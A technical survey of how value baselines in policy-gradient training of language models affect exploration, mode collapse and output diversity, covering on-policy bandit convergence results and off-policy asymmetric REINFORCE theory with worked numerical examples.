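# Value baselines in policy-gradient training of language models: effects on exploration and diversity

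## What a baseline does in a policy-gradient update

Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms in which the model produces an output, a reward function scores it, and an update raises or lowers the probability of that output in proportion to the score. Developers use these methods to train language models after pre-training, especially on mathematics and programming, where a simple rule can check the answer. Nearly all policy-gradient methods subtract a number, called the baseline, from the reward before the update. Textbooks present the baseline as a way to make updates less noisy, and under the conditions they assume, it does not change the average update.

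Research on how the baseline affects the variety of a model's outputs has produced two findings that seem to conflict. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) found that a high baseline keeps a model exploring, while *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) found that a high baseline makes it collapse onto very few outputs. Both papers support their claims with theorems and experiments. The most important difference between them is where the training samples came from, which matters because of how the update works.

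### The update and its sign

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. For a fixed prompt, the model is therefore a probability distribution over responses. This distribution is called a policy in reinforcement learning and written π, so π(y) is the probability of response y. Many implementations treat the entire response as a single action, as Lambert notes in the introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each prompt is then a bandit problem, in which the model takes one action and receives one reward.

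In the simplest case, the reward r(y) is 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. A policy's average reward is then its success rate.

The basic update comes from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, who named it REINFORCE. After sampling a response y, the algorithm changes the parameters θ by

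Δθ = α · (r(y) − V) · ∇log π(y)

Here α is the step size and V is the baseline. The gradient ∇log π(y) is the direction in parameter space that makes y more probable. The update moves the parameters along this direction in proportion to the advantage, r(y) − V, so a negative advantage makes y less probable.

Suppose the policy has one adjustable score (a logit) for each response, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: π(y) is proportional to exp(l(y)). Differentiating log π(y) then gives a very simple rule. Sampling y moves the logits by

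α · (r(y) − V) · (one-hot of y − π)

where the one-hot of y is a vector with 1 in the place of y and 0 elsewhere. Williams derived the two-output version, (r − b)(y − p), for a single logistic unit. A real language model has no separate logit for each response. Its responses share parameters, so a push on one of them also moves others in ways that this formula does not describe. The rule does hold exactly for the logits of a single token choice, because the model picks every token through a softmax over its vocabulary.

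In this example, the policy has three possible responses, A, B and C, with probabilities π = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). A and C are correct, B is wrong, and the step size is 1. The table gives the change in the three logits, in the order A, B, C, for each response the policy might sample.

| Sampled response | V = 0 | V = 0.5 | V = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, probability 0.6) | (0.4, −0.3, −0.1) | (0.2, −0.15, −0.05) | no change |
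| B (wrong, probability 0.3) | no change | (0.3, −0.35, 0.05) | (0.6, −0.7, 0.1) |
| C (correct, probability 0.1) | (−0.6, −0.3, 0.9) | (−0.3, −0.15, 0.45) | no change |
| Average over π | (0.18, −0.21, 0.03) | (0.18, −0.21, 0.03) | (0.18, −0.21, 0.03) |

With a baseline V, a success has weight 1 − V and a failure has weight −V. At V = 0, the update makes successful responses more likely and ignores failures, which Arnal and colleagues point out is the same as supervised learning on the good responses. At V = 1, it ignores successes and makes failed responses less likely. At V = 0.5, it uses both, each with half the weight.

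In the row for B at V = 1, the update lowers B's logit and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so A gains 0.6 and C gains only 0.1.

Whether a baseline V is high depends on how well the samples do. A baseline of 0.5 is low for a prompt that the model solves nine times in ten and high for one that it solves once in ten. The baseline offset Δ is V minus the mean reward of the distribution that produced the samples. If that distribution succeeds with probability p, a success has weight 1 − p − Δ and a failure has weight −(p + Δ), as *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives for a group of responses to the same prompt. Averaged over all responses, successes contribute an upward weight of p(1 − p − Δ) and failures a downward weight of (1 − p)(p + Δ). At Δ = 0, both equal p(1 − p). In general, the upward weight minus the downward weight is −Δ, whatever the success rate,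 so the downward weight is larger when the baseline is high.

### Why the baseline cancels on average

The bottom row of the table is the same for every V. That is no accident of the numbers, and the proof takes two lines. When the samples come from π, the baseline's average contribution to the update (leaving out the step size and the minus sign) is

V · Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = V · Σ ∇π(y)

= V · ∇ Σ π(y) = V · ∇1 = 0

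The first line uses the identity ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y), so π(y)∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y). The second uses the fact that probabilities sum to 1 however the parameters change. Williams's original proof uses the same fact, and Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) restate the argument for language models in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*.

For π = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) one can check it by hand. The average of (one-hot of y − π) has the following entries:

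- A: 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0
- B: −0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0
- C: −0.6 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Multiplying zero by a large baseline or a small one makes no difference.

The proof is short enough that its assumptions are all visible, and the later results on diversity come from dropping them.

**The samples come from the policy itself.** The π(y) that multiplies the gradient in the first line is the probability of *sampling* y. If the sampler is some other distribution μ, the sum becomes Σ μ(y)∇log π(y), which equals μ − π for softmax logits. With a sampler that picks A, B and C equally often, μ − π is about (−0.27, 0.03, 0.23), so the baseline multiplies a nonzero vector. Training is called on-policy when the samples come from the current policy and off-policy when they come from any other distribution.

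Training is often not strictly on-policy. Arnal and colleagues observe that rewards for code or web tasks can take minutes or hours to arrive, and that developers want to reuse expensive samples. By then the policy has changed. Han and Hu (2026) describe a less obvious source of mismatch in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. Most training systems generate text with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even when the parameters are identical.

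Importance sampling is a standard correction for off-policy data. It multiplies each sample's contribution by the ratio π(y)/μ(y), where π is the policy and μ is the sampler. With exact ratios, the baseline is again multiplied by Σ π(y)∇log π(y), which is zero, provided that the sampler can produce every response the policy can. But the ratio for a long response is a product of many token ratios and can span several orders of magnitude, so practitioners truncate it, clip it, or discard samples with extreme values. Han and Hu show that after any of these changes, adding a constant to the rewards generally changes the update. Subtracting a baseline is the same as adding a constant of the opposite sign, so the choice of baseline generally changes the update too.

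The baseline V can be moved outside the sum only because it does not depend on the sampled response. It may depend on the prompt and on the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, since those responses are drawn independently.

Some methods add a term that keeps the model near a reference model. On-policy, this term does not restrict the choice of baseline, which still cancels because the reward does not appear in the two lines above. Off-policy, the baseline may not cancel. According to *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), one common way of building the term into the update allows only one baseline value at the optimum.

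**The proof covers only the expected change in a single step.** A training run updates the policy using a finite number of samples, then draws its next samples from the updated policy. The columns of the table agree on average but describe very different individual steps, and these differences can build up over a run. Williams gave an example in 1992 of a unit with two outputs, both with positive rewards, and a baseline of 0. Each update makes the sampled output more probable, whether it is the better or the worse one, so the unit performs a random walk that drifts towards the better output but has some chance of ending at the worse one. With any baseline between the two rewards, every step makes the better output more probable.

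### The baselines in common use

The traditional reason for having a baseline is noise. In the example, the variance of a single-sample update (summed over the three logits) is about 0.20 at V = 0 and 0.18 at V = 1, but only 0.06 at V = 0.5. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so there is always one value that minimises it:

b* = E[r(y) · ‖∇log π(y)‖²] / E[‖∇log π(y)‖²]

This minimum-variance baseline, b*, which Han and Hu trace to a 2004 paper by Greensmith and colleagues, averages the rewards, giving more weight to responses with large gradients. In the example, b* is 0.52, while the mean reward is 0.7. Chung and colleagues argue that b* is typically below the mean because high-reward outputs become probable as training proceeds, which shrinks their gradients. In language models, b* also depends on response length, because longer responses have larger gradients. If longer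 responses also tend to get higher rewards, b* is above the mean, and if they tend to get lower rewards, it is below. Han and Hu conclude that the mean reward may be far from the minimum-variance baseline.

Hardly anyone uses b* in practice, because the gradient norms take a lot of compute. As Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shrinking the Variance*, the usual shortcut is to ignore the norms and use the best predictor of the reward, which is the policy's expected reward for the prompt, called the value function in reinforcement learning. Ignoring the norms seems to do little harm, at least in small problems. Williams reports simulations by Dayan from 1990 in which learning converged only slightly faster with the minimum-variance baseline than with the mean reward.

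The true value function is unknown, and methods differ in how they estimate it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind much of the early work on training language models from human feedback, learns a second large language model that predicts a separate value at every token. This second model uses extra memory and needs careful tuning. Most recent methods for reasoning models instead sample a group of G responses to the same prompt and use the group's average reward as the baseline, called the group-mean baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the best-known of these methods. Its original form also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but later work often omits this step.

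A group mean contains the reward of the very response from which one subtracts it, which breaks the independence assumption. The leave-one-out baseline repairs this by averaging over the other G − 1 responses only. The repair turns out to change almost nothing. Write r̄ for the group mean and bᵢ for the leave-one-out mean of response i. The other rewards add up to G·r̄ − rᵢ, so bᵢ = (G·r̄ − rᵢ)/(G − 1), and therefore

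rᵢ − bᵢ = G/(G − 1) · (rᵢ − r̄)

If one of four responses is correct, subtracting the group mean gives advantages of 0.75 for the correct response and −0.25 for each incorrect one. The leave-one-out baseline gives 1 and −1/3, which are the same numbers multiplied by 4/3. This factor is the same for every response in every group of that size, so adjusting the step size can offset it. Han and Hu therefore treat the two methods as equivalent in practice, and the choice between them does not matter for diversity.

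The mean reward of a prompt's sampled responses can be a noisy estimate of the value function. Zeng and colleagues note that even industrial training runs often draw 16 responses or fewer per prompt. At a success rate of one half, the mean of 16 responses has a standard error of 0.125, so the baseline for any one prompt can easily be a tenth above or below the true value. Some methods instead average over the whole batch of prompts. This reduces the noise but introduces a positive offset for hard prompts, whose baseline is above their own success rate, and a negative offset for easy prompts, whose baseline is below it. Zeng and colleagues propose a weighted mixture of the prompt mean and the batch mean, with weights that depend on how noisy the prompt mean is and how much prompts differ in difficulty.

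### Measuring how narrow a policy is

Claims that a policy "explores" or "collapses" need a quantity behind them, and the papers use several.

Entropy is the most common measure of diversity. It is defined as H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y), which is zero when one output has all the probability and largest when all outputs are equally likely. For (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) it is 0.90 with natural logarithms, against a maximum of 1.10 for three outputs. A fall in entropy, with probability concentrating on fewer outputs, is called sharpening. The sign of the advantage alone does not determine whether an update sharpens the policy. In the example, reinforcing the common success A at V = 0 lowers the entropy from 0.90 to 0.73, while reinforcing the rare success C raises it to 1.08. Pushing down the failure B at V = 1 lowers it the most, to 0.62, because most of the probability that B loses goes to A.

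The support of a policy is the set of outputs with non-zero probability. It is a cruder measure, but theorists like it because it gives sharp statements. A softmax with finite logits gives every output non-zero probability, so results about a shrinking support describe the limit that training approaches. In an actual run, the lost outputs only become too rare to sample.

Researchers often evaluate language models with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. For a single problem with success rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while a second model always solves one problem and never solves the other. Both have an average pass@1 of 0.5, but at k = 10 the first model's average is 0.999 and the second's is still 0.5. A policy that narrows can therefore maintain or improve its pass@1 while its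 pass@k at large k falls, although a low pass@k at large k may also mean that the model never had the ability.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy, compares two distributions: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)). It is zero only when they are identical, and it depends on their order. If a trained policy π drops an answer that the original model π₀ could give, KL(π₀‖π) becomes infinite, while KL(π‖π₀) can stay small. Developers normally use KL(π‖π₀) as the penalty that keeps a policy near its starting point, so the penalty limits drift but does not rule out dropping an answer. Korbak and colleagues write it into the reward as r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where β sets the strength. The average of this reward under π is the expected value of r(y) minus β·KL(π‖π₀). According to Lambert, many projects that train reasoning models on verifiable rewards now omit the penalty.

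## On-policy theory: why low baselines can lock in a choice

The cancellation proof covers only the average change in a single step, so it doesn't show how a baseline affects a whole run. Chung and colleagues showed that the baseline can determine whether a policy finds the best action or locks in a worse one, and that variance does not explain the difference.

Their theorems are about bandits with a small number of actions, called arms. Except where noted, the algorithm draws one arm from the current policy at each step, observes its reward and updates the policy.

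### Committal behaviour

Most of the theorems use the natural policy gradient, a version of the basic update that measures a step by how much it changes the policy rather than by how much it changes the parameters. For a softmax policy with one logit per arm, drawing arm a changes only the logit of a, by

α · (r(a) − V) / π(a)

The division by π(a) comes from the Fisher information matrix F = diag(π) − ππᵀ, which describes how sensitive the policy is to its logits. The natural gradient is a vector x that solves F·x = (one-hot of a) − π, where the right-hand side is the ordinary gradient. One solution is (one-hot of a)/π(a), and adding the same constant to all its entries doesn't change the softmax output.

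The baseline still cancels on average, because its average effect is to lower every logit by the same amount, αV.

The baseline does affect individual steps. When V is low, most draws have a positive advantage, so the algorithm becomes more likely to draw the same arm again, even if it is a poor one. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. When V is high, most draws have a negative advantage, so the algorithm becomes less likely to repeat an arm and more likely to try the others. This non-committal behaviour can slow learning, but it makes the algorithm less likely to get stuck on one arm.

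Take two arms with rewards 1 and 0, and let p = σ(θ) be the probability of the better one, where θ is a single logit and σ is the logistic function. The natural gradient then changes θ by

- α(1 − V)/p after a draw of the better arm
- αV/(1 − p) after a draw of the worse arm

The average change in θ is α for every V. With α = 0.5, p = 0.5 and V = 0.5, both draws raise θ by 0.5. With V = −1, the better arm raises θ by 2 and the worse arm lowers it by 1, which also averages to 0.5. Suppose the first three draws at V = −1 are all the worse arm. The probability p falls from 0.50 to 0.27, then to 0.16 and 0.09, so the next draw has a 91% chance of being the worse arm. The average change is still +0.5, but only because drawing the better arm would now raise θ by almost 11, and a run gets that increase only if it draws the better arm.

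### The chance of never recovering

For any fixed baseline below 0 and any fixed step size, the algorithm has a positive probability of drawing the worse arm of this two-arm bandit forever, with θ going to minus infinity (Proposition 1 of the paper).

To see why, note that every draw of the worse arm lowers θ by α|V|/(1 − p), which is at least α|V|. After t such draws in a row, starting from θ₀, the probability of the better arm is below exp(θ₀ − α|V|t). The chance of drawing the worse arm forever is the product of its probabilities at every step, and these approach 1 so quickly that the infinite product stays above zero. For θ₀ ≤ 0, Chung and colleagues give the lower bound

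P(worse arm forever) ≥ (1 − e^θ₀) · (1 − e^(θ₀ + αV))^(−1/(αV))

With a starting logit of −1, the better arm starts with a probability of 0.27. If αV = −0.5, the bound is (1 − e^−1) · (1 − e^−1.5)² = 0.632 × 0.604, or about 38%. The proof replaces a sum with an integral that starts one step too late, so the formula is slightly too high for some very negative starting logits. The 38% bound still holds here, because multiplying the actual probabilities gives about 48%.

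Nobody would deliberately choose a baseline of −1 for rewards of 0 and 1, but rewards of 1 and 2 with no baseline give exactly the same updates, because each update depends only on the difference between reward and baseline.

### Thresholds around the minimum-variance baseline

A baseline of −1 also gives a large variance, so noise could explain this failure. Proposition 2 separates the effect of the baseline from the effect of variance. In the two-arm bandit, the minimum-variance baseline b* is 1 − p, where both draws raise θ by exactly α and the variance is zero. Chung and colleagues study baselines of the form V = b* + ε. Because the variance is quadratic in V, ε and −ε give the same variance but different behaviour.

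| Value of ε | Position of the baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| below −1 | below both rewards for every policy | positive probability of ending on the worse arm |
| between −1 and 1 | between the two rewards for some policies | convergence to the better arm |
| 1 or more | above both rewards for every policy | θ eventually exceeds any given value, but may fall back |

The proofs leave ε = −1 itself open, though in simulations some runs seemed to get stuck near the worse arm.

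The thresholds are easier to understand when ε is converted into the baseline offset Δ, the baseline minus the mean reward. The mean reward is p, so Δ = 1 − 2p + ε. When a policy almost always draws one arm, the mean reward is close to that arm's reward, so the arm's advantage is close to −Δ. Further draws therefore make the dominant arm more probable if Δ is negative and less probable if Δ is positive. Δ is about 1 + ε near the worse arm, where p is close to 0, and about ε − 1 near the better arm, where p is close to 1. For ε between −1 and 1, the baseline therefore pushes the policy away from the worse arm and towards the better one. If ε is below −1, it pushes the policy towards whichever arm already dominates, and if ε is above 1, it pushes the policy away from that arm.

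Convergence is also less steady for negative ε within the middle range. When ε is between −1 and 0 and the policy strongly favours the better arm, a single draw of the worse arm can lower θ so much that it has to climb again from a low value. This can happen repeatedly, but each climb has a positive chance of lasting, so the policy eventually converges. When ε is between 0 and 1, every draw raises θ once p has passed ε.

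### A case where less noise is worse

The minimum-variance baseline works with two arms, but Theorem 1 shows that it can fail with three. In the theorem's setup, the rewards are 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy starts out uniform. The baseline then starts at about 0.57, which is below the second-best reward, so drawing the second-best arm makes the policy more likely to draw it again.

This gap remains even if the algorithm keeps drawing the second arm. As the arm becomes dominant, its gradient shrinks and its reward gets less weight in the minimum-variance formula, so the baseline falls towards 0.5, the average of the other two rewards, while the mean reward rises towards 0.7. The offset approaches −0.2, and every further draw raises the second arm's logit by at least a fixed amount. The argument behind Proposition 1 then applies, so the algorithm can draw the second arm forever.

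Any fixed baseline between 0.7 and 1 prevents the policy from locking in a worse arm. Chung and colleagues call this a gap baseline because it lies between the best and second-best rewards. Drawing the best arm raises its logit, and drawing either of the others lowers that arm's logit, so the best arm gains probability at every step. The policy converges to the best arm with probability 1, although the updates are noisier. Chung and colleagues conclude that a good baseline gives good outcomes a positive advantage and the rest a negative one.

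Choosing a gap baseline normally requires knowing the two best rewards. Verifiable rewards are an exception because wrong answers get 0 and correct ones get 1, so any baseline strictly between 0 and 1 separates them. The trap in Theorem 1 requires a graded reward, such as a score from a learned reward model, under which a mediocre answer's reward can exceed the baseline.

Chung and colleagues attribute the practical success of the value function, or mean reward, to its usual position above b*. The exact relation is

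mean reward = b* − Cov(r, ‖∇log π‖²) / E[‖∇log π‖²]

The covariance tends to turn negative once the gradients of high-reward arms have shrunk, but it can be positive early in training, which puts the mean reward below b*. In the two-arm bandit with p = 0.1, for example, the mean reward is 0.1 and b* is 0.9. So the value function's position relative to b* cannot fully explain why it protects a policy that starts out favouring the wrong arm.

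The failure theorems also assume that the algorithm samples from its own policy. In Proposition 3, a separate sampler draws the arms, and exact importance ratios correct the updates. The natural gradient then converges to the best arm with any bounded baseline, as long as the sampler's smallest probability falls more slowly than 1/√t. A mixture of the policy and a uniform distribution meets this condition. The sampler keeps trying the other arms whatever the policy has become, so the algorithm still gets the samples it needs to correct bad updates.

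### The committal rate and the value baseline

When the baseline is the mean reward, Δ is exactly zero, so the outcome near a dominant arm depends on how fast that arm's advantage shrinks towards zero, not on the sign of the offset. Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* that the natural gradient with this baseline converges to the best arm.

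Their analysis starts from the chance of drawing the same arm forever. If the probability left for all other arms at step t is 1/t², starting at t = 2, this chance is the product of the factors 1 − 1/t² over all steps, which is 1/2. If the remaining probability is 1/t instead, the product after T steps is 1/T, which goes to zero, so the algorithm is certain to try another arm eventually. The boundary between the two cases is a decay of about 1/t.

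The committal rate, which Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, measures where an algorithm lies relative to this boundary. Imagine that the algorithm draws arm a at every step from the start. The committal rate on a is

κ = sup { k ≥ 0 : t^k · (1 − π_t(a)) stays bounded as t grows }

where π_t is the policy at step t. A remaining probability that decays like 1/t gives κ = 1, and one that decays exponentially gives κ = ∞. If κ is above 1 for an arm that is not the best, the algorithm has a positive probability of never leaving it.

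Without a baseline and with positive rewards, each draw of arm a under the natural gradient raises its logit by at least a fixed amount, so κ = ∞. A value baseline slows this down. For rewards between 0 and 1,

r(a) − V = Σ π(a′) · (r(a) − r(a′)) ≤ 1 − π(a)

where the sum is over the other arms a′. The closer the policy gets to always drawing a, the smaller the advantage of a becomes. Its logit grows only like log t, the remaining probability shrinks no faster than 1/t, and κ = 1. The algorithm therefore keeps trying other arms. When it draws a better one, the mean reward can rise above r(a), and from then on each draw of a lowers its probability.

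Mei and colleagues show that the expected shortfall from the best reward decreases at a rate of 1/t from any starting policy. With noise-free rewards, a constant step size is enough, and the mean reward never falls. Drawing an arm with a reward above the mean makes that arm more probable, drawing one below it makes that arm less probable, and either change raises the mean. With noisy rewards, a good arm can return a bad result, and the proof needs a step size proportional to π(a) · |r(a) − V|.

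The paper argues that the baseline works by making updates less aggressive, and that variance reduction cannot explain its effect. Without a baseline, the expected squared size of the natural-gradient step is Σ r(a)²/π(a). With a value baseline, it contains the terms (r(a) − V)²/π(a). Both grow without limit as the policy concentrates on one arm, yet only the algorithm without a baseline can fail. The argument is convincing for noise-free rewards with a constant step size. It is weaker for noisy rewards, because the factor π(a) in the prescribed step size cancels the division by π(a), so the actual steps are bounded.

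### Limits of the on-policy results

The natural gradient is unusually prone to lock-in. With the ordinary gradient, drawing the worse arm at a negative baseline lowers θ by α|V|p, so the steps shrink as p does. If the worse arm is drawn repeatedly, p falls roughly like 1/(α|V|t), slowly enough that the better arm eventually comes up. Chung and colleagues show in Proposition 4 that the ordinary gradient finds the better of two arms with any bounded baseline, if the step sizes decrease at a suitable rate. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) also proves convergence for a range of baselines. But convergence can be very slow, and Chung and colleagues report that in practice the ordinary gradient can still stay near the worse arm when the baseline is negative.

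*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) analyzes bandits with noise-free rewards, a single best arm and any fixed step size. The policy converges to the best arm with either the true value baseline or no baseline, so a low baseline delays learning here but does not permanently lock in a worse arm. The baseline still affects the path to convergence. With the value baseline, every draw after some point makes the best arm more probable, whereas with no baseline, some draws keep making it less probable, however long training runs, if any other arm has a positive reward.

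The step size also matters. In experiments with a reward that drops to zero beyond a threshold, *Zero Collapse* (2026) found that a baseline prevented most sudden losses of reward at a small fixed learning rate, but did not prevent failed runs at a rate ten times larger. With adaptive step sizes, which are standard in language-model training, the baseline made much less difference.

The theorems also assume that each action has its own logit, or a separate logit in every state in the extension by Mei and colleagues to tasks with several steps. A language model does not satisfy this assumption, and it can sample only a tiny fraction of its possible responses, so a guarantee that it will eventually try all of them has little practical value. Even in a bandit, moving away from a suboptimal action can take a long time. Mei and colleagues simulated 20 arms with noisy rewards, in which the best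 arm had a mean reward of about 0.97 and the runner-up about 0.95. The algorithm started with a probability of 0.88 on the runner-up and needed around 8 million steps to move away from it, even though it used the true mean reward as its baseline.

The convergence theorems' main limitation for diversity is that they assume a single best arm and end with a policy that always draws it. They describe how a policy keeps exploring until it finds the best answer, but not whether several equally good answers survive. The update rule partly answers this question. Suppose a policy has learned to give only correct answers, each with reward 1. With the mean reward as baseline, every advantage is zero, so the mixture of answers does not change. With V = 0, every draw still reinforces the sampled answer at the expense of the other correct ones. Under the natural gradient, the argument behind Proposition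 1 then applies to each correct answer, so the policy can lock into one just because it was sampled first.

### The argument that value baselines cause mode collapse

In these theorems, the value baseline protects exploration. In the AI Alignment Forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023) instead blame it for mode collapse, their term for a policy that concentrates on very few outputs. They argue that an algorithm such as PPO, which subtracts a value estimate, can extract unlimited reinforcement from one kind of rewarded event.

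In their example, a model continues the phrase "We had a" with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. Each word starts with probability one half. The value estimate starts at 0 and is set to the latest reward after each draw, and each update adds the advantage to the logit of the sampled word.

| Draw | Advantage | Probability of "wedding" afterwards | New value estimate |
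|---|---|---|---|
| wedding | 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| party | −0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| party | 0 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| wedding | 0.5 | 0.88 | 1 |

Each return to "party" lowers the value estimate, so the next "wedding" has a positive advantage again, and the "wedding" logit grows without limit. Another objection in the post is that the value baseline penalises any attempt worse than the current average, which discourages the model from exploring variations that might lead to something better.

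TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn propose subtracting a prediction q(a) of the reward for the action taken, instead of the average over all actions. They call the result the action-conditioned TD error, or ACTDE (TD stands for temporal difference, a method for learning value estimates). In the example, "wedding" gains one logit on its first draw. After that, its prediction matches the reward, so its updates stop. "Party" gains half a logit in the same way, and the policy settles at 62% "wedding" and 38% "party".

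In general, this simple version multiplies the initial probability of each action by e^r(a) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The policy that maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty with β = 1 has the same form, which fits the authors' hope that ACTDE would reduce the need for such a penalty. However, the result depends on how fast the predictions are updated. If each prediction moves only a tenth of the way to the observed reward at each update, the total change in each logit is ten times as large. The cancellation proof also does not apply to the prediction q(a), because q(a) depends on the sampled action. ACTDE changes the average update and no longer maximises expected reward.

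The authors tested ACTDE on a three-layer transformer that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. With PPO, the model immediately learned the best strategy, alternating between cooperating and defecting. With ACTDE, it at first alternated with high probability and then drifted towards a more random policy, though results were inconsistent across ten trials. The authors suspected that the model was heading for uniformly random play, in which case ACTDE would preserve diversity by making the model lose what it had learned. They also planned a comparison on language models playing text adventures, but the models did not learn to play.

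In the comments on *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, one reader replied that the value estimate oscillates because the learning rate never decreases, and that collapse really comes from too little exploration. The classic remedy is to try every action infinitely often while becoming greedy only in the limit. TurnTrout answered that ACTDE converges even with a constant learning rate. Another reader pointed out that earlier work had used action-dependent baselines to reduce variance, with an extra term to correct the bias. A later study traced the benefit of one such method to a bug in its implementation.

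The bandit theorems support the reply on one point. With the true mean reward as baseline, nothing oscillates, and the logit of "wedding" still grows without limit because always choosing "wedding" maximises the expected reward. The remaining dispute is whether this is a failure. It is if the reward is only a rough guide to what people want, or if variety is valuable in itself.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-level Mode Collapse In Reinforcement Learning*, argue that when a problem has many solutions of comparable quality, maximising expected return produces collapse by itself, even under idealised learning dynamics. They call insufficient exploration an incomplete explanation. If they are right, an on-policy baseline can delay or speed up this kind of collapse but cannot remove its cause, because it leaves the objective unchanged.

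## Off-policy theory: why high baselines shrink the set of answers

In on-policy training, the baseline cancels from the average update, so the on-policy theorems describe how sampling noise affects individual runs. When the samples come from a fixed sampler μ without importance-ratio correction, the baseline stays in the average update and affects the outcome even with unlimited data. A high baseline then narrows the policy, which is the opposite of its on-policy effect.

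### What an offset adds to the update

Without importance ratios, the average update (leaving out the step size) is

E_μ[(r(y) − V) · ∇log π(y)]

where E_μ is the average over responses drawn from μ. Let V^μ be the sampler's mean reward, so that V = V^μ + Δ. The update then splits into two parts:

E_μ[(r(y) − V^μ) · ∇log π(y)] − Δ · E_μ[∇log π(y)]

The second part is the gradient of a KL divergence. By definition, KL(μ‖π) = Σ μ(y) log μ(y) − Σ μ(y) log π(y). Only the last sum depends on the policy's parameters, so ∇KL(μ‖π) = −E_μ[∇log π(y)], and therefore

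update with baseline V = update with baseline V^μ + Δ · ∇KL(μ‖π)

This holds for any differentiable policy, including a full language model, because the derivation doesn't require separate logits. A high baseline pushes the policy away from the sampler, in the direction that increases KL(μ‖π), while a low baseline pushes it towards the sampler, as supervised training on all the sampled responses, both right and wrong, would.

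Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) derived the same term in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* and cite an earlier version in a 2016 paper by Le Roux. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* both rewrite a lowered baseline as a group-mean baseline plus a term that imitates the sampler. The second paper, which uses a KL-regularised objective, interprets the imitation term as pessimism, the principle that a learner should be cautious where its data are sparse. *Don't Let Gains FADE* reports that Arnal and colleagues recommend adding 0.01 to the baseline, but their paper suggests lowering it by about 0.1.

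A high baseline pushes the policy away from the sampler, which favours dropping responses rather than exploring, because KL(μ‖π) becomes infinite if the policy drops a response that the sampler gives. A low baseline penalises dropping responses for the same reason.

With one logit per response, ∇KL(μ‖π) is π − μ. Each time the sampler draws y, a positive baseline lowers the logit of y by V and raises every logit, including y's, by V times its current probability. On average, response y loses Vμ(y) and gains Vπ(y). On-policy, these amounts are equal. Off-policy, a response that is more likely under π than under μ gains more than it loses, because the sampler doesn't draw it often enough to cancel the gain. So a high baseline amplifies whatever change the policy has already made. If μ = (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and the policy has moved to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), an offset of 0.1 adds (0.02, 0, −0.02) to the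 logits at every step.

When the policy and the sampler are identical, the added term is zero. Many training systems generate a batch of responses with a copy of the current policy, make several updates, and then copy the policy again. The first update after each copy is the same on average for every baseline. The effect of the offset grows as the policy drifts from the copy, so the choice of baseline matters more when the system makes more updates between copies.

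### Asymmetric REINFORCE

Arnal and colleagues studied this uncorrected update under the name asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE). It maximises

J(π) = E_μ[(r(y) − V) · log π(y)]

which is not the policy's expected reward, so the algorithm may not find the best policy. Their intuition for preferring a low baseline is that a model has little to learn from another model's failures, since it might never have produced them itself.

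Their theorems assume a finite set of responses with one logit each, a sampler that can produce all of them, and the exact average update. Averaging the single-draw logit change, (r(z) − V) · (one-hot of z − π), over the sampler gives

change in logit of y = μ(y)(r(y) − V) − π(y)(V^μ − V)

We call the first term, a(y) = μ(y)(r(y) − V), the pull on y. It stays constant as long as the sampler does. It depends on both the reward and how often the sampler produces y, so a common good response can have a larger pull than a rare excellent one. The second term, Δ · π(y), changes with the policy.

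When V is below V^μ, the second term is negative. It lowers a response's logit more as the response becomes more probable, so the leading response can level off before its probability reaches 1. When V equals V^μ, the second term is zero. Each logit then changes at a constant rate, and the response with the highest rate becomes exponentially more probable relative to the others. When V is above V^μ, the second term is positive and raises the logits of probable responses the most, which makes them more probable and raises their logits even faster.

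J is strictly concave in the logits (apart from adding a constant to all of them) when the baseline is below V^μ, linear when it equals V^μ, and strictly convex when it is above V^μ. The starting policy therefore doesn't affect the result when the baseline is low, but can decide it when the baseline is high. Theorem 4.2 of the paper gives the limits.

| Baseline | Limit policy |
|---|---|
| V < V^μ | π(y) = max(a(y) − τ, 0) / (V^μ − V), from any starting policy |
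| V = V^μ | only the response with the largest pull; tied responses keep their initial proportions |
| V > V^μ | from almost any start, a single response, which depends on the starting policy |

The constant τ in the first row is chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. If V is below every reward, τ is zero and all responses keep a positive probability. Once V exceeds the lowest reward, τ is positive, and the formula subtracts it from every pull. This removes the responses with the smallest pulls, and as V rises towards V^μ, the set of remaining responses can only shrink.

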